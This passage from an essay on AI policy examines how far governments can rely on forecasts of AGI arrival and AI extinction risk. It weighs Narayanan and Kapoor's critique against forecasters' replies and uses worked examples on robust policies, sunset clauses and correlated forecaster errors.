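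Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough to make a forecast credible. A good record on elections, they say, wouldn't make anyone believe a forecast of an alien landing. They add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

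Those enormous numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that chance differences between the questions hide the difference between the forecasters. If both answer the same questions, and all the true probabilities are below 1 percent, a rough calculation using squared error suggests that about 800 questions would be needed to tell them apart, which is a lot of work but possible. The result still wouldn't settle the matter, because skill at forecasting rare events might not carry over to extinction.

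Finally, they argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove a bias they share.

The wording of questions is another reason to doubt forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critique of how the institute asks its questions, cites a survey about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5 percent when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they were asked for odds of one in some number.

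#### The reply

Forecasters have answered that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is making an estimate that nobody can check. They also point out that governments have to plan for nuclear escalation, which has hardly more precedents. And forecasts can be more accurate than commentary on events that seem unique. By February 11, 2022, 13 days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 70 percent, while some newspapers and magazines were still arguing that it wouldn't happen.

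The Ukraine example is good evidence that forecasters can predict wars a few weeks ahead, when troops are already at the border. It is little evidence that they can predict extinction, which may have no comparable warning sign.

The better part of the reply is that numbers expose inconsistency. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also puts the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1 percent, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These can't all be right, because 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is higher than one in a million. Nobody would have noticed if she had used the words "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying". But consistent numbers can still be wrong, so this is more a reason to use probabilities in an argument than to trust them.

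How much the unreliability of forecasts matters depends on the policy. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that costs 0.1 percent of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whether the government uses the median expert's forecast of 3 percent or the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent. A measure that costs 5 percent isn't worth taking on either forecast. If the cost is between 0.38 and 3 percent, the decision depends on which forecast the government believes, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it has no good way to choose.

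#### How far the objection reaches

Their argument is about extinction, and it weakens as the question becomes more ordinary.

| | Test scores next year | Arrival of AGI | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases to count | Many | None | None |
| Theory to calculate from | Fairly regular trends | Disputed models | None |
| When anyone can score it | Within a year | Once, if people agree on a definition | Never |

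The objection hardly applies to short-run capability forecasts. There are past cases, and people have measured forecasters' skill. Forecasters have also mostly erred the other way, by expecting too little of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise models that derive an AGI date from the brain's computing power, saying their assumptions are far more tenuous than those about asteroids. But AGI forecasts vary less than extinction forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed moves AGI dates by 10 to 15 years. A shift that large would ruin a plan that depends on one year, but the forecasts are still of some use for a plan that covers several decades.

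### Two kinds of policy

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can avoid much of the dispute by separating robust policies, which make sense whenever AGI arrives, from timeline-contingent ones. The robust policies include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking trends and setting up forums for international coordination. The timeline-contingent ones include strict near-term safety requirements, which depend on AGI being close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which depends on AGI being far away.

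In an invented example, a government is considering two policies in January 2027. A team that tests AI systems would cost $20 million a year and save $15 million a year by finding faults in ordinary software. A licensing system for large training runs would cost the economy $40 million a year. Either would prevent a loss of $300 million when AGI arrives. But the licensing rules suit current technology, and after five years developers will have moved on to methods the rules don't cover.

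| Net benefit ($ million) | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | +295 | +260 | +185 |
| Licensing with no end date | +260 | −320 | −920 |
| Licensing that lapses after three years | +260 | −120 | −120 |

The testing team is worth having whenever AGI arrives, but licensing is worth having only if AGI comes soon. If the three dates are the only possibilities, and the two later ones are equally likely, permanent licensing is justified only if the probability of AGI in 2028 is at least about 70 percent. The three-year limit lowers that threshold to about 32 percent. Adding an end date therefore does more to justify the policy than most improvements in forecasting could.

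The example also shows that a modest-sounding policy may not be robust. If the testing team found no faults in ordinary software, it would lose $160 million in the 2050 case. Sarma and colleagues are probably right that expertise and testing are useful in most futures, but their claim depends on everyday benefits that somebody has to check.

#### Preparing too little or too much

A common argument for planning around early dates, set out by Sarma and colleagues, is that being unprepared is much worse than being prepared too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for staff and testing equipment that it could use anyway.

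They also set out the case against it. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules burden start-ups more than large companies, discourage open models and can obstruct the use of AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". If a possible catastrophe is large enough, the argument can justify almost any expense.

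They recommend looking for actions that do well in many futures. That is good advice for cheap measures, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to adopt an expensive one that is worthwhile only if AGI is near.

Forecasters' track record gives officials a little guidance. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance, which is a reason to have safeguards ready earlier than the median forecast suggests. But Todd notes that most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Officials therefore have more reason to hurry a defence against AI-assisted hacking than a programme for mass unemployment. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise basing security measures on demonstrated capabilities and labour policy on observed economic effects, although they add that governments need to build the means of helping workers before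 those effects appear.

Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. If panel members have done the same, an official who moves the panel's dates earlier will be correcting the same mistakes a second time and will overshoot.

#### Does a more precise date change anything?

One campaigner for a pause on frontier AI development argues that most timeline updates are irrelevant to anyone with a good plan. The campaigner says the danger has been high and close enough to act on for at least two years, and that a plan that changes with every new model was too fragile from the start. Others reply that forecasts alert people who haven't thought about the danger, including officials.

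The campaigner is right that many forecast updates don't change the decision. If a safeguard is worth adopting at any probability above 30 percent, raising the estimate from 60 to 70 percent makes no difference, but raising it from 25 to 35 percent does. The case for a pause does depend on timelines, though its supporters sometimes suggest otherwise, because each year of a pause forgoes whatever benefits AI would have brought. The case for starting one now is much stronger if dangerous systems are two years away than if they are 23 years away, unless today's systems are already too dangerous to build on.

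### How relying on forecasts could make decisions worse

The possible harms of relying on timelines don't all have the same support. Some have documented examples, while others are mostly plausible stories.

The same campaigner reports seeing people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 to look for faster, often worse ones. This is an anecdote, but the mistake is easy to make. Suppose one project produces 5 units of benefit a year from the start, and another produces nothing for two years and then 15 units a year. Both stop mattering when AGI arrives, which is equally likely to be in 1, 2 or 12 years. If AGI arrives at the median date of two years, the quick project produces 10 units and the slow one produces none. Averaged over all three dates, however, the slow project produces 50 units and the quick one 25, because the slow project produces 150 units if AGI takes 12 years.

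The nearest documented case is Anthropic's plan for an extremely secure research environment, which the company postponed in May 2026, apparently in part because of its timeline. This is a single case of delay, and nobody has counted how often organisations give up such work entirely.

Belief in a short timeline could lead a government to lock in a bad rule too early, but there seems to be no clear case of this so far. AI rules do go out of date, as the EU's computing threshold has as a measure of risk, but legislators didn't choose that threshold because of a forecast that AGI was near. For now this harm is a reasonable conjecture, and giving rules end dates is an easy way to guard against it.

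Forecasters may share the same errors, since there is evidence that they move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who have each given several dates for AGI. During 2025, only Todd moved his forecast earlier, while several others, including Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters defined AGI differently and the author had to guess some of their ranges.

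The forecasters all saw the same new models, so the fact that their forecasts moved together doesn't prove they copied each other. But some of them rely on each other's views. Lifland and colleagues disclose that Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate than the survey data suggested, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher. Deferring in this way is sensible for one forecaster, but it makes the group's agreement less informative.

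The cost can be large. If *n* forecasters each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by six years. If their errors are independent, their average forecast is typically wrong by about seven months. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by more than four years, and adding another thousand forecasters would hardly reduce the error. Nobody knows the correlation for AGI dates. It is also unclear whether shared errors have led to a worse decision anywhere, though a government that treated the researchers' 2054 date for mathematics as a thousand independent opinions would have been badly surprised.

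Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, readers worried that if 2027 passed quietly, people would use the failure to dismiss every other warning about AI. The worry is reasonable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of five dated predictions a 20 percent chance should expect four of them to fail, and an audience that remembers only the dates will count four false alarms.

So far, little evidence suggests that missing a predicted date does a forecaster lasting damage. Amodei and Altman are both on AI Forecast Ledger's list of misses for 2025, and their proposals for slowing AI development still received serious attention in November 2026. Heads of large companies may be an exception, since people have to listen to them anyway. A small research group or campaign has only its reputation to rely on, so the same mistake might hurt it much more.

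Readers can also lose out by giving up on a forecaster too soon. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates several years later, and a sceptical official would have had some justification for no longer following its work. But that official would have missed the next three revisions, which all moved the dates earlier.
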